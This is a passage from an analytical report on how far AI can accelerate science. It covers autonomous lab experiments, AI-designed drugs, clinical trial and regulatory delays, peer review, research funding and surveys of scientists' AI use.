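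In the clearest recent example of an AI running physical experiments, Smith, Wong and colleagues connected OpenAI's GPT-5 to a robotic laboratory that Ginkgo Bioworks runs in Boston (*Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*). They asked GPT-5 to make one fluorescent protein as cheaply as possible by cell-free protein synthesis, which uses a mixture of cell contents instead of living cells. GPT-5 designed plates holding hundreds of tiny reactions, the robots mixed and measured them, and GPT-5 analysed the results and designed the next round.

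In six rounds over six months, the system tested about 36,000 mixtures. It cut the cost of a gram of protein from $698, the best published figure, to $422. Only two of 480 plates had a basic design error. But when the researchers tried one of the new mixtures on 12 other proteins, it made only six in easily visible amounts.

People still did a lot of the work. Ginkgo's staff wrote all the robots' instructions and prepared, loaded and unloaded the ingredients. When results varied too much, they reformulated ingredients that were clumping or hard to dispense. They bought the extra ingredients GPT-5 suggested, except for most of the enzymes, which they couldn't find. They also improved the cell extract and the DNA. Costs dropped sharply in the fourth round, but by then GPT-5 had also gained internet access, data-analysis tools and a paper describing the previous record, so it is hard to say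 which change mattered most. It is also unclear how much GPT-5's reasoning contributed beyond the large number of tests, since a simpler search program might have done well in the same laboratory.

In the report's terms, GPT-5 did a large share of the tasks and had considerable physical reach, but it had very little authority. People set the goal and restricted GPT-5 to designs the laboratory could run. The problem also suited GPT-5 unusually well, because a fluorescent protein glows when the reaction works and a machine can measure the glow in seconds. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) acknowledges that the result covers one protein and one system, and that laboratory work still needs experienced operators.

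Smith and colleagues say that supplies, not staff, make up most of the cost of experiments in such laboratories. AI usually can't reduce spending on supplies, but here it did, and a laboratory can now make about 1.65 times as much of this protein for the same money.

Other automated laboratories work on narrower problems with more specialised software. Ding describes one that improves proteins, one that mixes battery electrolytes, and one that maps how a material's properties change with its composition. There is also encouraging evidence from materials science that software can choose experiments better than people. One model, trained on successful and failed attempts to grow materials, picked conditions that worked 89% of the time, compared with 78% for conditions that human experts picked, so its failure rate was half theirs.

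*Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* describes a laboratory announced by Capable, a San Francisco startup, that gets from an AI's drug design to experimental data in 24 hours. Only one of the laboratory's six components is AI that designs drugs. Most of the time savings came from people and buildings. The company built its own animal facility, obtained approval for its procedures in advance and kept vets and researchers on standby.

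### Giving instructions to people

Amodei's virtual biologist doesn't need robots, because it can tell people which experiments to run. Two AI systems described in *Nature* in 2026, Google DeepMind's Co-Scientist and FutureHouse's Robin, work roughly like this. Robin searched the literature and proposed a treatment for dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness, and people carried out the laboratory tests. A reader commenting on *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* noted that Robin suggested particular cells and materials for the test, but the laboratory used others that were quicker to get. The systems did weeks or months of reading and analysis in hours, but the experiments took their usual time.

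The best test of whether AI can teach laboratory work gave mostly disappointing results. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with very little laboratory experience. They randomly gave 77 access to leading AI models and the internet, and the other 76 access to the internet alone. Over eight weeks, participants had 39 four-hour sessions to work out how to do several laboratory tasks without human help. The main measure was whether they completed three of the tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA, and producing a type of virus that doesn't cause disease.

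Four of the 77 with AI (5.2%) completed all three, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), not a significant difference. More AI users succeeded at growing cells (69% compared with 55%), and they did so about six days sooner. The models were much less help with assembling DNA, often giving wrong sequences or recommending the wrong materials. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, probably because a hand movement is easier to learn by watching someone do it.

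The trial could easily have missed a real benefit, because so few people finished that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6 times. That range rules out a huge effect in 2025, but a useful one remains possible.

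The trial is weak evidence about newer models, because it ran from June to August 2025 and GPT-5 became available only partway through. Choosing the right DNA sequence is a computing task, so later models may well avoid the errors that held participants back. Better spoken or visual guidance might also help with manual skills, but that can't be inferred from this trial. The trial also tested beginners working alone, whereas a principal investigator usually directs graduate students who already know how to handle cells. An AI directing trained technicians would have a much easier job. The trial is mainly relevant here as a warning about benchmarks, because the models had scored very well on written tests of the same kind of biology.

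### Drugs designed with AI

According to IntuitionLabs' *AI Drug Discovery FDA Approvals* (2026), the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had not approved any AI-designed drug by October 2026. This is weaker evidence against AI than it sounds, because the first such drug, DSP-1181, entered human trials only in January 2020. At the usual pace, a drug starting then would win approval in mid-2030.

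DSP-1181 won't be that drug, because its developer dropped it. IntuitionLabs lists other failures. BEN-2293 didn't work well enough in patients in 2023, and the company Schrödinger stopped work on SGR-2921 in 2025 after two patients died from the treatment.

Other drugs developed with AI have done better. *AI Meets IPF* describes promising Phase IIa results for rentosertib, a treatment for a disease that scars the lungs. AI found both the drug's target and its molecule, so rentosertib is the best test so far of whether AI can choose a target. But a Phase IIa trial is small and mostly checks whether a larger one is worthwhile. Takeda's psoriasis pill, zasocitinib, met its goals in two Phase III trials, and more than half of the patients had clear or almost clear skin by week 16, according to Talent500's *Takeda’s AI-Designed Psoriasis Pill Delivers Strong Late-Stage Results*. Psoriasis already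 has effective drugs, including pills, so this result is better evidence that AI can help design a good molecule than that it can discover a new way to treat a disease.

One drug's success or failure is weak evidence about AI, since drugs designed without AI also succeed and fail. Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute’s Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, compares success rates at small drug companies. Over the latest three years, 75% of programmes that used AI succeeded in Phase I, a substantially higher share than at similar companies that didn't use it. Success rates in Phase II were about equal, and too few programmes have finished Phase III to compare. The number of AI programmes is small, and companies that use AI may differ in other ways, such as being better funded.

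The pattern makes sense, though. Most of these programmes used AI to design a molecule for a known target. A well-designed molecule is less likely to be toxic, so it is more likely to pass Phase I. Phase II mainly tests whether acting on the target helps patients, and a better molecule for the wrong target still fails. If the whole industry raised its Phase I success rate from 47% to 75% and nothing else changed, each approval would take nine drugs entering Phase I instead of 15. It would still take seven in Phase II and two in Phase III, where most of the patients are.

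People did most of the physical work on all of these drugs. They made the compounds, ran the animal studies, recruited patients and treated them. AI took over part of the thinking in the preclinical stages, which make up a fifth of the timeline.

### Which delays are irreducible

Amodei thinks a major project may have an "irreducible minimum" duration because biological processes can only go so fast. The evidence suggests this minimum is often much shorter than projects now take.

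In the Ginkgo experiment, each reaction normally needed 20 hours to run, so six rounds account for five days of the six months. The rest went on tasks such as waiting for robots, preparing ingredients and fixing problems. Zasocitinib's main results came after 16 weeks, yet Phase III trials last over three years on average. A psoriasis drug that needed 16 weeks of treatment in Phase II, another 16 in Phase III and a further year of safety checks would require about 1.6 years of treatment and observation, compared with the 9.2 years that the three phases usually take. Most of the remaining time goes on recruiting patients, setting up hospitals, analysing results and deciding what to do next.

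This partly supports Amodei, who expects most limits to be overcome with time. But he expects this to happen through intelligence, and at Capable it happened mostly through construction and staffing. More autonomy would remove some delays immediately but barely shorten others.

| Source of delay | Effect of more autonomous AI | What else it would take |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, designing experiments, analysing data | Removes most of it | Permission to act on the results |
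| Preparing samples, making compounds, queuing for instruments | Small | Robots, laboratories and technicians |
| Waiting for accelerators and other large facilities | Small, beyond better planning | New facilities, which take years to build |
| Recruiting patients and the gaps between trials | Moderate | More hospitals taking part and faster decisions |
| Cells growing, animals ageing, diseases progressing | Almost none | Better laboratory models or early signs of success |
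| Finding rare side effects | Almost none | Thousands of volunteers |

Better planning can reduce how often a project has to wait for biological experiments. If GPT-5 had needed three rounds instead of six, the project would have saved 60 hours of reaction time and probably months on the other steps. An AI that designs more informative experiments saves the most time when each round is slow, as in animal studies, but the remaining rounds still take their full time.

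Some trials have to be long because the disease develops slowly. A treatment to prevent dementia in healthy 60-year-olds, for example, might need a trial of ten years or more. Researchers could shorten the trial by measuring an early sign that predicts who will fall ill, such as a protein in the blood. They would then face Scannell and Bosley's problem in the clinic, because the early sign is only as useful as its correlation with the disease. If no treatment has yet prevented the disease, researchers can't be sure that lowering the protein will do so until they have followed treated patients for long enough to see who falls ill.

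## Whether autonomous AI could get past regulators and institutions

The three phases of trials for a new drug take about nine years on average, although treating and observing patients might need only 1.6 years for a disease like psoriasis. During much of the rest, people are arranging things, seeking permission and making decisions, and in principle they could do all of that faster. Forecasters disagree about whether a capable enough AI would bring that about. Amodei assumes that a well-behaved AI would obey the law, so it couldn't simply ignore the rules. His argument that it would get past them anyway runs roughly like this:

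1. Institutions are slow largely because the evidence they receive is weak. Trials are long because most new drugs barely work.
2. Powerful AI would design treatments that work very well, and would do much of the work of testing them.
3. Institutions move quickly when the evidence is strong. Where they don't, AI could help people reform them, or help set up places where trials involve less bureaucracy.
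4. So institutional limits would loosen enough for medicine to make 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10.

The opposing argument combines points from Arena Magazine and *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*:

1. Many limits are decisions about who bears a risk, who answers for a mistake and who gets scarce money.
2. Only the people with authority over those decisions can change them, and what they usually lack is the will, not the ideas.
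3. Better AI supplies ideas and evidence, but not authority or political agreement.
4. So these limits will ease when people choose to ease them, however capable AI becomes.

The opposing argument puts too little weight on evidence, since regulators do approve very effective drugs faster. Amodei's argument is weakest where he expects AI to help reform the system, because American healthcare has never lacked reform plans. The two arguments therefore lead to different predictions mainly where delays have little to do with the quality of the evidence.

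### What made the COVID-19 vaccines fast

Amodei's main example is the mRNA vaccines, which he says regulators approved in nine months and arguably should have approved in about two. Nine months is the time from Moderna's first human dose, in March 2020, to its emergency authorisation that December. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) first fully approved an mRNA vaccine in August 2021.

The vaccines worked extremely well, which certainly helped. In Pfizer and BioNTech's trial, 162 people who received a placebo fell ill, compared with eight who received the vaccine. But the trial also produced cases quickly because the virus was spreading widely. If the disease had struck only one person in 1,000 each year, the placebo group of about 18,300 people would have needed almost nine years to produce 162 cases.

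A trial needs fewer cases when the effect is very strong. If ten people fell ill and all ten had received the placebo, chance alone would produce that result in only about one in 1,000 trials. Ten cases of the rarer disease would take about six and a half months to occur. So Amodei is right that strong effects can greatly shorten a trial, but its length still depends on how often people fall ill.

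Money also helped speed up the COVID-19 vaccines. Companies usually wait for the results of one trial phase before paying for the next, because most drugs fail. This time they overlapped the phases and manufactured doses before they knew whether the vaccines worked, and the US government committed more than $10 billion to the effort. Scientists had also studied related coronaviruses for years, and regulators reviewed data as it came in. Governments did this for a handful of products in an emergency, but a tenfold rise in new medicines would require something similar for hundreds.

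A better vaccine would not have shortened the safety follow-up. The FDA wanted at least half of the participants to have two months of follow-up after their last dose. Pfizer's second dose came three weeks after the first, so the trial would have taken nearly three months even if everyone had joined on the first day. To authorise the vaccine in two months, regulators would have had to accept less follow-up.

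The follow-up they did require could not reveal every danger. With roughly 20,000 people vaccinated, Pfizer's trial could rule out only side effects more common than about one in 7,000. Doctors discovered the rare blood clots linked to two other COVID-19 vaccines after millions of people had received them. Regulators accepted this risk because the virus was killing thousands of people a day. They would probably be less willing to accept it for a new hay fever tablet.

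### Could each drug take a year?

Amodei thinks his forecast is compatible with about a year per drug and "a few tries" for each disease. It could also hold at a slower pace. If a disease needs three attempts in sequence, they would fit within a decade at three years each, but not at five.

The leukaemia drug imatinib is a useful test of how quickly a drug can be approved because it worked so well. Prasad and Makary (2026), in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*, point out that its effect is visible in national cancer statistics. The FDA approved it in 2001, just under three years after the first patient took it, because it restored patients' blood counts. The agency didn't wait to see how long patients lived. Even so, approval took three times as long as Amodei's estimate, though it was still fast enough for his forecast.

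Drugs that people take for years have a firmer minimum development time. Under the international guideline ICH E1, a company developing a long-term drug for a disease that isn't life-threatening should treat at least 100 people for a full year before approval. Even with a short early trial and a quick review, the total is well over a year.

Imatinib also had a quick endpoint, the measurement that shows whether a treatment worked. Blood counts and many infections change within weeks. Heart attacks, broken hips and dementia are rare in any one year, so a trial to prevent them has to be very large or very long. Amodei recognises this problem for ageing, where he thinks the most important need may be a reliable biological marker that improves only when people's health does.

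Until researchers have such a marker, regulators must decide how far to trust an imperfect one. In 2021 the FDA approved the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab because it cleared a protein suspected of contributing to the disease from the brain, although the agency's outside advisers thought the evidence of benefit to patients was inadequate. The drug's maker discontinued it in 2024. A more capable AI might find a better marker, but somebody would still have to decide when the evidence for it was good enough.

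Amodei argues more convincingly that people generally use new medicines once they are approved, unlike nuclear power or supersonic aircraft. The main institutional delays in medicine therefore come before approval, where regulators have been trying to reduce them.

### What regulators changed in 2025 and 2026

An American company must file an application with the FDA before testing a new drug in people. According to *Operation TrialBlazer* (2026), the US health department's reform plan, companies file an average of 380 days after requesting an advisory meeting. The FDA then has 30 days to object. Ethics review and contract negotiations can delay the first patient's enrolment by as much as 13 more months. With average preparation and the longest of those later delays, about 800 days pass between the meeting request and the first enrolment, including 30 for the FDA's formal review.

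If AI did all the preparation instantly, those 800 days would shrink to about 425. HHS thinks that companies submit too much data because the FDA has not explained clearly what it needs, and that clearer requirements could save 6 to 12 months. AI could help companies work out the requirements, but the FDA can also publish them itself, and it has started to. In September it launched a pilot that pairs drugmakers with research institutions to prepare applications, as Wu reports in *FDA launches pilot program to speed up early US drug research* (2026).

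Drug development usually pauses between trial phases, and "continuous" trials could shorten or remove the pause, according to the FDA (2026). BMJ Group's *US pushes real time clinical trials to eliminate “dead time” in approvals* reports that the agency is testing this in two trials, in which AI sends agreed signals about safety and effectiveness to reviewers while the study runs. Bloomberg Law's *FDA Plans to Speed Up Drug Trials With Real-Time Data, AI* (2026) quotes the FDA's chief AI officer telling reporters that this could save "months, if not years". The trials have not yet shown how much time they save.

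The European Commission proposed a Biotech Act in December 2025 with shorter deadlines for authorising trials that run in several countries. Britain's new trial rules, in force since April 2026, put a joint review by the medicines regulator and an ethics committee into law. Regulators have also begun to accept evidence that AI helped to produce. In March 2025 the European Medicines Agency accepted an AI tool that helps pathologists score liver biopsies in trials, and the FDA accepted it that December. A pathologist still has to approve the scores.

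The change with the most direct effect on the standard of proof came in February 2026, when Prasad and Makary, then senior FDA officials, announced that the agency would by default require one main trial instead of two, plus supporting evidence such as a well-understood mechanism. The agency may still ask for two if, for example, the mechanism is vague. The change is smaller than it sounds, because more than half of the 49 new medicines that reached the market in 2020 did so with one main trial, according to BioPharma Dive (2026). It should also save more money than time, because companies often run the two trials side by side.

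How safe it is to approve drugs after one trial depends on how many of the candidates work. Prasad and Makary calculate that a useless drug has a 2.5% chance of passing one trial and a 0.06% chance of passing two. Suppose companies test 1,000 drugs, of which 100 work, and a trial detects a working drug 90% of the time. With one trial, about 90 working drugs and 23 useless ones would pass, so a fifth of the drugs that passed would be useless. With two trials, fewer than 1% would be. If 500 of the 1,000 drugs worked, only about 3% of those that passed one trial would be useless.

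These figures leave out the supporting evidence, which would lower the error rate. But they suggest that if AI chose candidates better, regulators could safely ask for fewer trials. If AI only produced many more plausible candidates, requiring only a single trial would let through more drugs that don't work.

An ordinary trial may be impossible for gene therapies and other treatments made for one patient or a few. Arena Magazine asked in January 2025 how the FDA would handle such drugs. Thirteen months later, the agency issued a draft "plausible mechanism" framework, which Arnold & Porter describe in *FDA Advances a "Plausible Mechanism" Framework for Rare Disease Drug Development* (2026). So regulators can draft a framework for a new kind of medicine within a year or two.

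It is less clear whether the changes will last. The one-trial policy pushed out at least one senior official, according to BioSpace's *FDA Will Now Default to One Clinical Trial for Drug Applications*. Gardner reports in *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as ‘acting’ commissioner* (2026) that by December 2026 the FDA again had an acting commissioner, and that some analysts expect no permanent one before President Trump's term ends. A later commissioner could reverse a default more easily than a law.

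The FDA also has more than 1,000 vacancies after losing many staff in 2025 (Bilodeau, 2026, *The FDA has over 1k open jobs*). Ten times as many new medicines would mean roughly 490 a year. With the same number of reviewers, the queue would grow unless AI cut their work on each application by nine-tenths.

### Peer review: more papers and the same reviewers

Peer review, in which experts judge a paper before a journal or conference accepts it, is also limited by a shortage of qualified people. AI can increase the number of papers much faster than the number of experts able to review them.

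Theoretical computer science faced this early because AI became good at proofs. Its leading conference, the Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), received about 800 submissions in each of the last two years. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* describes the organisers' worry that authors could now use AI to solve important open problems without understanding the problem or the field. For 2027, they limited each author to five submissions, published every submission with its authors' names, and asked for a video in which an author explains the work.

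The committee had expected 1,200 to 1,600 submissions, and perhaps many more without new rules. The public list of STOC submissions has 1,665 papers. If each needed three readers, the committee's 99 members would have about 50 papers each, up from 24 at the old volume, though they can ask outside experts for help. The limit on submissions per person restrains people who submit a lot, but it would not reduce submissions from a thousand newcomers with one paper each.

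In 2026, about 20% of submissions to the machine-learning conference ICLR had no author qualified to review other papers. The organisers rejected a quarter of these without a full review and accepted the rest at about half the rate of committee members' papers. For 2027, a rule aimed at newcomers limits each author to one such paper. The organisers acknowledge that some of these papers were excellent, so the rule will probably shut out some good work. Submissions still rose from about 20,000 to 60,000, according to STOC's figures.

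Some of the additional papers are good. Feige (2026) observes in *A track system for handling submissions to competitive TCS conferences* that papers made almost entirely by AI, and as good as those at major conferences, are becoming more common. If AI is doing more good research, the rising number of papers is partly a sign of progress, and limits on submissions hold back some of that progress.

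AI can also make reviewing faster. Before its 2026 conference, STOC offered authors feedback from a tool based on Google's Gemini that could find technical mistakes (*Automated Pre-Submission Feedback*). For 2027, its reviewers may use language models too. Making submissions public helped, because reviewers can give a public paper to an AI without breaking confidentiality. Other conferences are unsure. *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2025) sets out two policies for the same conference, one that bans language models in reviewing and one that allows them to help reviewers understand a paper.

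How much AI can widen this channel depends on which part of the judgment is the bottleneck. ICLR's organisers distinguish correctness, which is mostly objective but can take enormous effort to verify, from significance, which they call entirely subjective. AI can do much of the checking, and nearly all of it for formal proofs. It can't lengthen a conference or increase its audience's attention, so somebody still has to choose which papers people will hear about.

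Peer review probably holds back science less than *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* suggests. Revisions can take years, as the essay says, but every STOC author must post the paper publicly before the deadline, so other researchers or their AI systems can use the result months before the committee decides. Review mostly controls credit, and through credit, jobs and grants. An AI has no career, so slow review would delay an autonomous system's research only if the system needed approval to get something else, such as money.

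### Research money

Research often has to wait for funding. *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* puts the wait for a successful grant in biomedicine at 12 to 18 months, and most proposals need years of revision first. A programme that needed three grants in succession could spend three to four and a half years of a decade waiting. The essay argues that a decision within four weeks would help more than an AI that analysed data ten times faster.

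AI makes grant proposals easier to write but doesn't increase the funding available. If applications double and the budget stays the same, the chance of success halves, and each laboratory has to apply twice as often to receive the same amount. One scientist submitted more than 40 applications to the US National Institutes of Health in a single round. In 2025 the agency limited each scientist to six a year and said it would not consider applications that AI had substantially written.

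Funders could use AI to sort proposals in days, but they would then have to accept its judgment or check it. A rich company can skip grant review by funding its own research, as Google DeepMind did with AlphaFold. If AI companies pay for their own laboratories, grant committees will limit universities much more than they limit the fastest researchers. Self-funding is the most plausible way for AI to get past an institution, and it depends more on money than on intelligence.

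### Which limits would yield to AI

These cases involve three kinds of limit. AI could help people satisfy some existing rules faster. Other rules would slow AI down until people changed them. People may also want to keep some decisions for themselves, even if an AI could make them well.

| Limit | Could AI speed it up under present rules? | What people would have to decide | Does more autonomy help? |
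|---|---|---|---|
| Preparing trial applications and reports | Yes, a lot | Very little | A bit, since supervised AI can do most of it |
| Contracts between companies and hospitals | Partly | Whether AI may negotiate and sign | Yes, if people give it the authority |
| Length of safety follow-up | No | How much risk to accept | No |
| Number of main trials | No | How much proof to require | Only indirectly, by choosing better drugs |
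| Checking that a paper is correct | Yes, especially formal proofs | Whether to trust the check | Yes |
| Deciding which papers and projects matter | Partly | Whether to hand over the choice | It may make people less willing |

AI's effect is most certain and least dramatic in the first row. Contracts better show what autonomy could add. A hospital and a drugmaker can spend weeks or months agreeing on a budget, and AI agents acting for each side might settle it in an afternoon. But the agents would need permission to make binding commitments, and a hospital's lawyers might not give it however good the agents were.

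Faster paperwork also can't fix a badly designed trial. In *HHS plan to speed drug research won’t remove ‘self-inflicted’ delays* (Bilodeau, 2026), Francisco Beca, an executive at a company that applies AI to trials, says that companies often design trials poorly and that regulatory speed doesn't guarantee scientific success. HHS found that companies could have avoided 45% of the changes they made to trial plans after starting. AI could help companies plan trials better now, under existing rules and with close human supervision.

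### Competition and accidents

Countries that want drug trials have a reason to loosen their rules. China's share of the world's Phase I trials passed the American share in 2021. FDA's *America Must Address Early Clinical Development* (2026) compares up to two years for a Phase I trial in the United States with nine months in China, and presents the reforms as a response. Preparation takes about 380 days in the United States and 220 in China, according to Cooley's *HHS and Congress Push to Streamline and Onshore Clinical Trials* (2026). HHS reports that a trial in Australia can start within 70 days of the final plan.

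AI could make this competition stronger. If it produced thousands of promising drugs, places to test them would become scarce, and a country that allowed more trials would attract more of the industry. This is a better reason to expect looser rules than the hope that AI will persuade legislators, and it requires only a large supply of good candidates, not autonomy.

So far, though, competition has mostly affected how quickly trials start. A company that tests its drug in China still needs the FDA's approval to sell it to Americans. In 2022 the agency refused to approve the lung cancer drug sintilimab because its main trial had taken place only in China. HHS notes that China's most flexible route into human testing involves some loss of oversight and quality control. Companies don't always want looser rules, since a firm with an approved drug benefits when its rivals have to meet strict standards.

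Accidents, by contrast, can slow a field down. In 1999 an 18-year-old, Jesse Gelsinger, died in a gene therapy trial at the University of Pennsylvania. The FDA halted the university's gene therapy trials, investors left the field, and the agency did not approve a gene therapy for an inherited disease until 2017. Gene therapy also had technical problems to solve in those years, so the accident explains only part of the delay. In 2006 six healthy volunteers in London received an experimental antibody within minutes of one another, and all six suffered organ failure. European regulators then advised companies to leave time between the first doses.

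Running many trials at once would bring accidents sooner. Suppose one first trial in 1,000 ends in a disaster of this kind. Going from 100 such trials a year to 1,000 would raise the average from one disaster a decade to one a year, with each trial as safe as before. AI-designed drugs would have to be ten times safer to keep disasters as rare as they are now, and the public would probably blame AI for any that happened. The massive parallelism that Amodei relies on for his tenfold rate therefore makes stricter rules more likely.

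### When more autonomy brings more restriction

After an accident, regulators may treat a technology differently depending on whether a person is in charge of it. In October 2023 a driverless Cruise car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian whom another car had just struck, and dragged her along the road. California suspended Cruise's permits to run cars without drivers but let it keep testing with a person at the wheel.

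Research institutions are setting similar limits before any disaster. STOC lets authors use AI throughout a project if they disclose it. But all authors must be human, and STOC's *Author Video Instructions* require a human author to give the talk. Reviewers can reject a paper because the talk was poor. If an AI did all the work alone, its result could therefore get into the conference only if a person first learned it well enough to explain it for 20 to 30 minutes.

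AISTATS, a conference on AI and statistics, forbids reviewers from handing their judgment to a language model. The conference NeurIPS (2026) ran an AI detector on its position papers, which argue for a view. The detector marked 28.2% of them as largely written by AI. Authors whose papers show heavy AI involvement must now produce a record of how they used AI.

These rules make sense because a person who can't explain a paper can't answer for its mistakes. ICLR's organisers go further and expect people always to be the ones who decide whether a result is understandable and important. On that view, people keep this role even if AI becomes better at it. Regulators may take the same position on who signs for the safety of a drug.

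This means AI could become more capable without being given more permission to act. An AI that prepared trial applications under supervision would probably face few new rules. One that chose the dose, enrolled the patients and decided when to stop the trial would save more time, but people would have to give up decisions they have kept for sixty years, and a single bad outcome could make them take those decisions back.

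## What scientists' use of AI shows so far

Scientists can ask a chatbot for help with a paper without anyone's approval, so such tools have spread through research much faster than AI that acts on its own authority. Surveys, usage records and studies of published papers now show fairly well how many scientists use them and what changes when they do. Fast and slow forecasters draw opposite conclusions from these figures.

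### How many scientists use AI

Publishers' surveys in 2025 found that about three in five researchers use AI. In Elsevier's survey of 3,200 researchers, 58% used it, up from 34% a year earlier, according to Cursor's *Elsevier reports*. In Wiley's survey of more than 2,400, 62% did, up from 45% in 2024, according to Briefly's *AI is saving time and money in research*.

Surveys in 2026 found higher figures. Российская газета's *Около 85% ученых применяют искусственный интеллект в своей работе* (2026) reports that 85% of about 1,200 scientists in Russia use AI, and that 68% of those users do so at least weekly and 35% every day. PolicyViz (2026) reports that 84% of 322 public policy researchers who responded in April and May had used an AI assistant in the past year, and a third used one daily. In Google's *AI in Science: Early Insights*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) found that nearly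 half of more than 600 scientists use some form of AI every day.

Some of the apparent growth comes from differences in what the surveys asked. In June 2024, well before Elsevier found 58%, about 80% of 6,215 researchers at Germany's Max Planck and Fraunhofer societies said they used AI, according to Digital Watch's *Most German researchers now use AI*. But the question covered AI tools of every kind, as *Who Uses Artificial Intelligence in Research* explains. Because 44% of respondents had used them only a few times, how often researchers use AI is more informative than whether they have ever used it.

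Papers are a poor guide to AI use, because nearly half of authors surveyed by Oxford University Press did not fully disclose theirs (Times Higher Education, *Researchers ‘not fully disclosing’ AI use, OUP survey reveals*, 2026). Wide use also doesn't prove that scientists find AI valuable. In a *Nature* poll of 1,907 scientists, 63% thought the risks of using AI to analyse data and literature outweighed the benefits, yet almost 60% expected to fall behind without it (reported by BizPac Review, 2026).

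### Writing help, specialised models and agents

Scientists use AI mostly for reading and writing. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analysed more than half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists on a free ChatGPT plan. Reading and writing made up over half of the average scientist's messages. The scientists followed up after about a third of their requests to ask for clarification, checks or changes. *青年科学家引领“AI先行”科研发现* (冯, 2026) reports similar results from a Springer Nature survey with more than 10,400 responses. Nearly half of respondents often used AI to find information and edit text, and far fewer used it to review papers.

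Codreanu and colleagues catalogued more than 2,600 specialised models, such as AlphaFold, and found that scientists use them about as much as they use coding assistants. Scientists use general assistants for coding and manuscripts, and specialised models for predictions, simulations and generating data. A biologist might get a protein's structure from a specialised model and help with the write-up from a chatbot, so a survey that covers only chatbots misses much of how scientists use AI.

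Agents that carry out several steps on their own are newer and less common. *81% of Social Scientists Use AI Tools* (Hiller, 2026) reports that in early 2026, 81% of 1,260 quantitative social scientists used chatbots and 20% used coding agents. By October, regular agent use in those disciplines had doubled to 40%, according to Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026). *How Do Scientists Use Claude Code?* describes a much lower estimate, based on a count of public code listing Anthropic's agent as co-author. It put adoption at up to 3.4% among economists and social scientists and about 1.4% in mathematics and environmental science. These figures are probably far too low because much research code never becomes public, but they are useful for comparing fields.

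Anthropic's *AI for scientific discovery* (2026) gives the most detailed breakdown by task and field. Benjamin Jones, whose equation for research tasks appeared earlier, led the study with Johannes Hermle and Lukas Althoff. They sorted 207,049 research sessions from August and September 2026 by topic and task, and compared them with estimates of how researchers spend their research time.

| Task | Share of research time | Share of Claude chat sessions | Share of Claude Code sessions |
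|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 27.6% | 33.7% | 48.1% |
| Writing and communication | 16.0% | 32.0% | 17.6% |
| Data gathering | 28.6% | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| Ideas and hypotheses | 7.1% | 4.2% | 2.1% |

The same team surveyed 528 scientists, who ranked ideas and data gathering as the two activities that matter most to results, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026). Scientists therefore use Claude least for what they consider most important, though a session that Anthropic's software labels as analysis may well include some thinking about hypotheses. *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026) reports that in a test on 5,000 invented transcripts, the software identified the field correctly 83% of the time and the specific task 69% of the time.

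Computer scientists are 4.3% of the world's researchers but account for 32.7% of the Claude Code sessions. Mathematicians, statisticians and social scientists also use Claude heavily relative to their numbers, while chemists and doctors use it lightly. A year earlier, Wiley had found that mathematicians and statisticians were among the slower adopters. Those two groups may have caught up since, or a few heavy users may account for most of their sessions.

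Anthropic also has a product for researchers, Claude Science. 新智元's *一周只上3天！Anthropic 35页报告：全球科研产出或拉爆16倍* (2026) reports that Claude worked largely on its own in more than 70% of sessions there, compared with 23.7% on ordinary Claude, and that a typical session covered work that would take a person about ten hours. These sessions are closest to what fast forecasters have in mind, but they come from people who sought out a specialist tool.

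### More successful scientists, narrower topics

The largest study of AI's effects on science mostly covers specialised methods, not chatbots. In *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, later published in *Nature*, Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024) examined 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. They left out computer science and mathematics, where many researchers develop AI methods themselves.

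To find the papers that used AI, the researchers trained a language model called BERT on articles from AI journals and conferences, then applied it to every title and abstract. It scored 0.875 against experts' labels on 1,320 papers, where 1 would mean no missed papers and no false alarms. It flagged 310,957 papers, or 0.75% of the total. The most common methods included support vector machines and image-recognition networks, which are much older than ChatGPT.

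Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who didn't and received nearly five times as many citations. They also became project leaders 1.37 years sooner.

Much of that gap could exist even if AI had no effect. Hao and colleagues classify scientists by whether they have published an AI paper, and a prolific scientist has more chances to publish one. If AI papers were distributed at random, a scientist with three papers would have about a 2% chance of having at least one, and a scientist with 30 would have about a 20% chance. Prolific scientists would then be overrepresented among AI users. Better-funded laboratories may also adopt new methods sooner. Hao and colleagues found that the advantage persisted among scientists with similar early careers, which removes some of this bias, but they say they can't fully establish cause.

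The study also found that AI papers covered a narrower range of topics. It placed each paper in a mathematical space where papers on similar subjects lie close together, and samples of AI papers covered 4.63% less of that space than samples of other papers. Papers that cited the same AI paper were also 22% less likely to cite one another, which suggests that scientists were working on the same popular problem without building on each other's work. AI use was concentrated in topics with plentiful data, and the topics' funding and earlier impact explained little of that concentration.

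The 4.63% figure compares two kinds of paper and doesn't measure a change in science as a whole. AI papers are under 1% of the total, so they can't have narrowed science by nearly that much. They also share a vocabulary of networks and training, which could make them look alike even when their subjects differ. The drift towards data-rich topics seems a more reliable finding, and it matters more for forecasts because autonomous AI that learned from existing data might also drift towards those topics.

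### More papers after language models

*Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) draws on 2.1 million preprints (papers posted before peer review) from January 2018 to June 2024. They came from arXiv, which covers mostly physics, mathematics and computing, bioRxiv, which covers biology, and SSRN, which covers social science and law.

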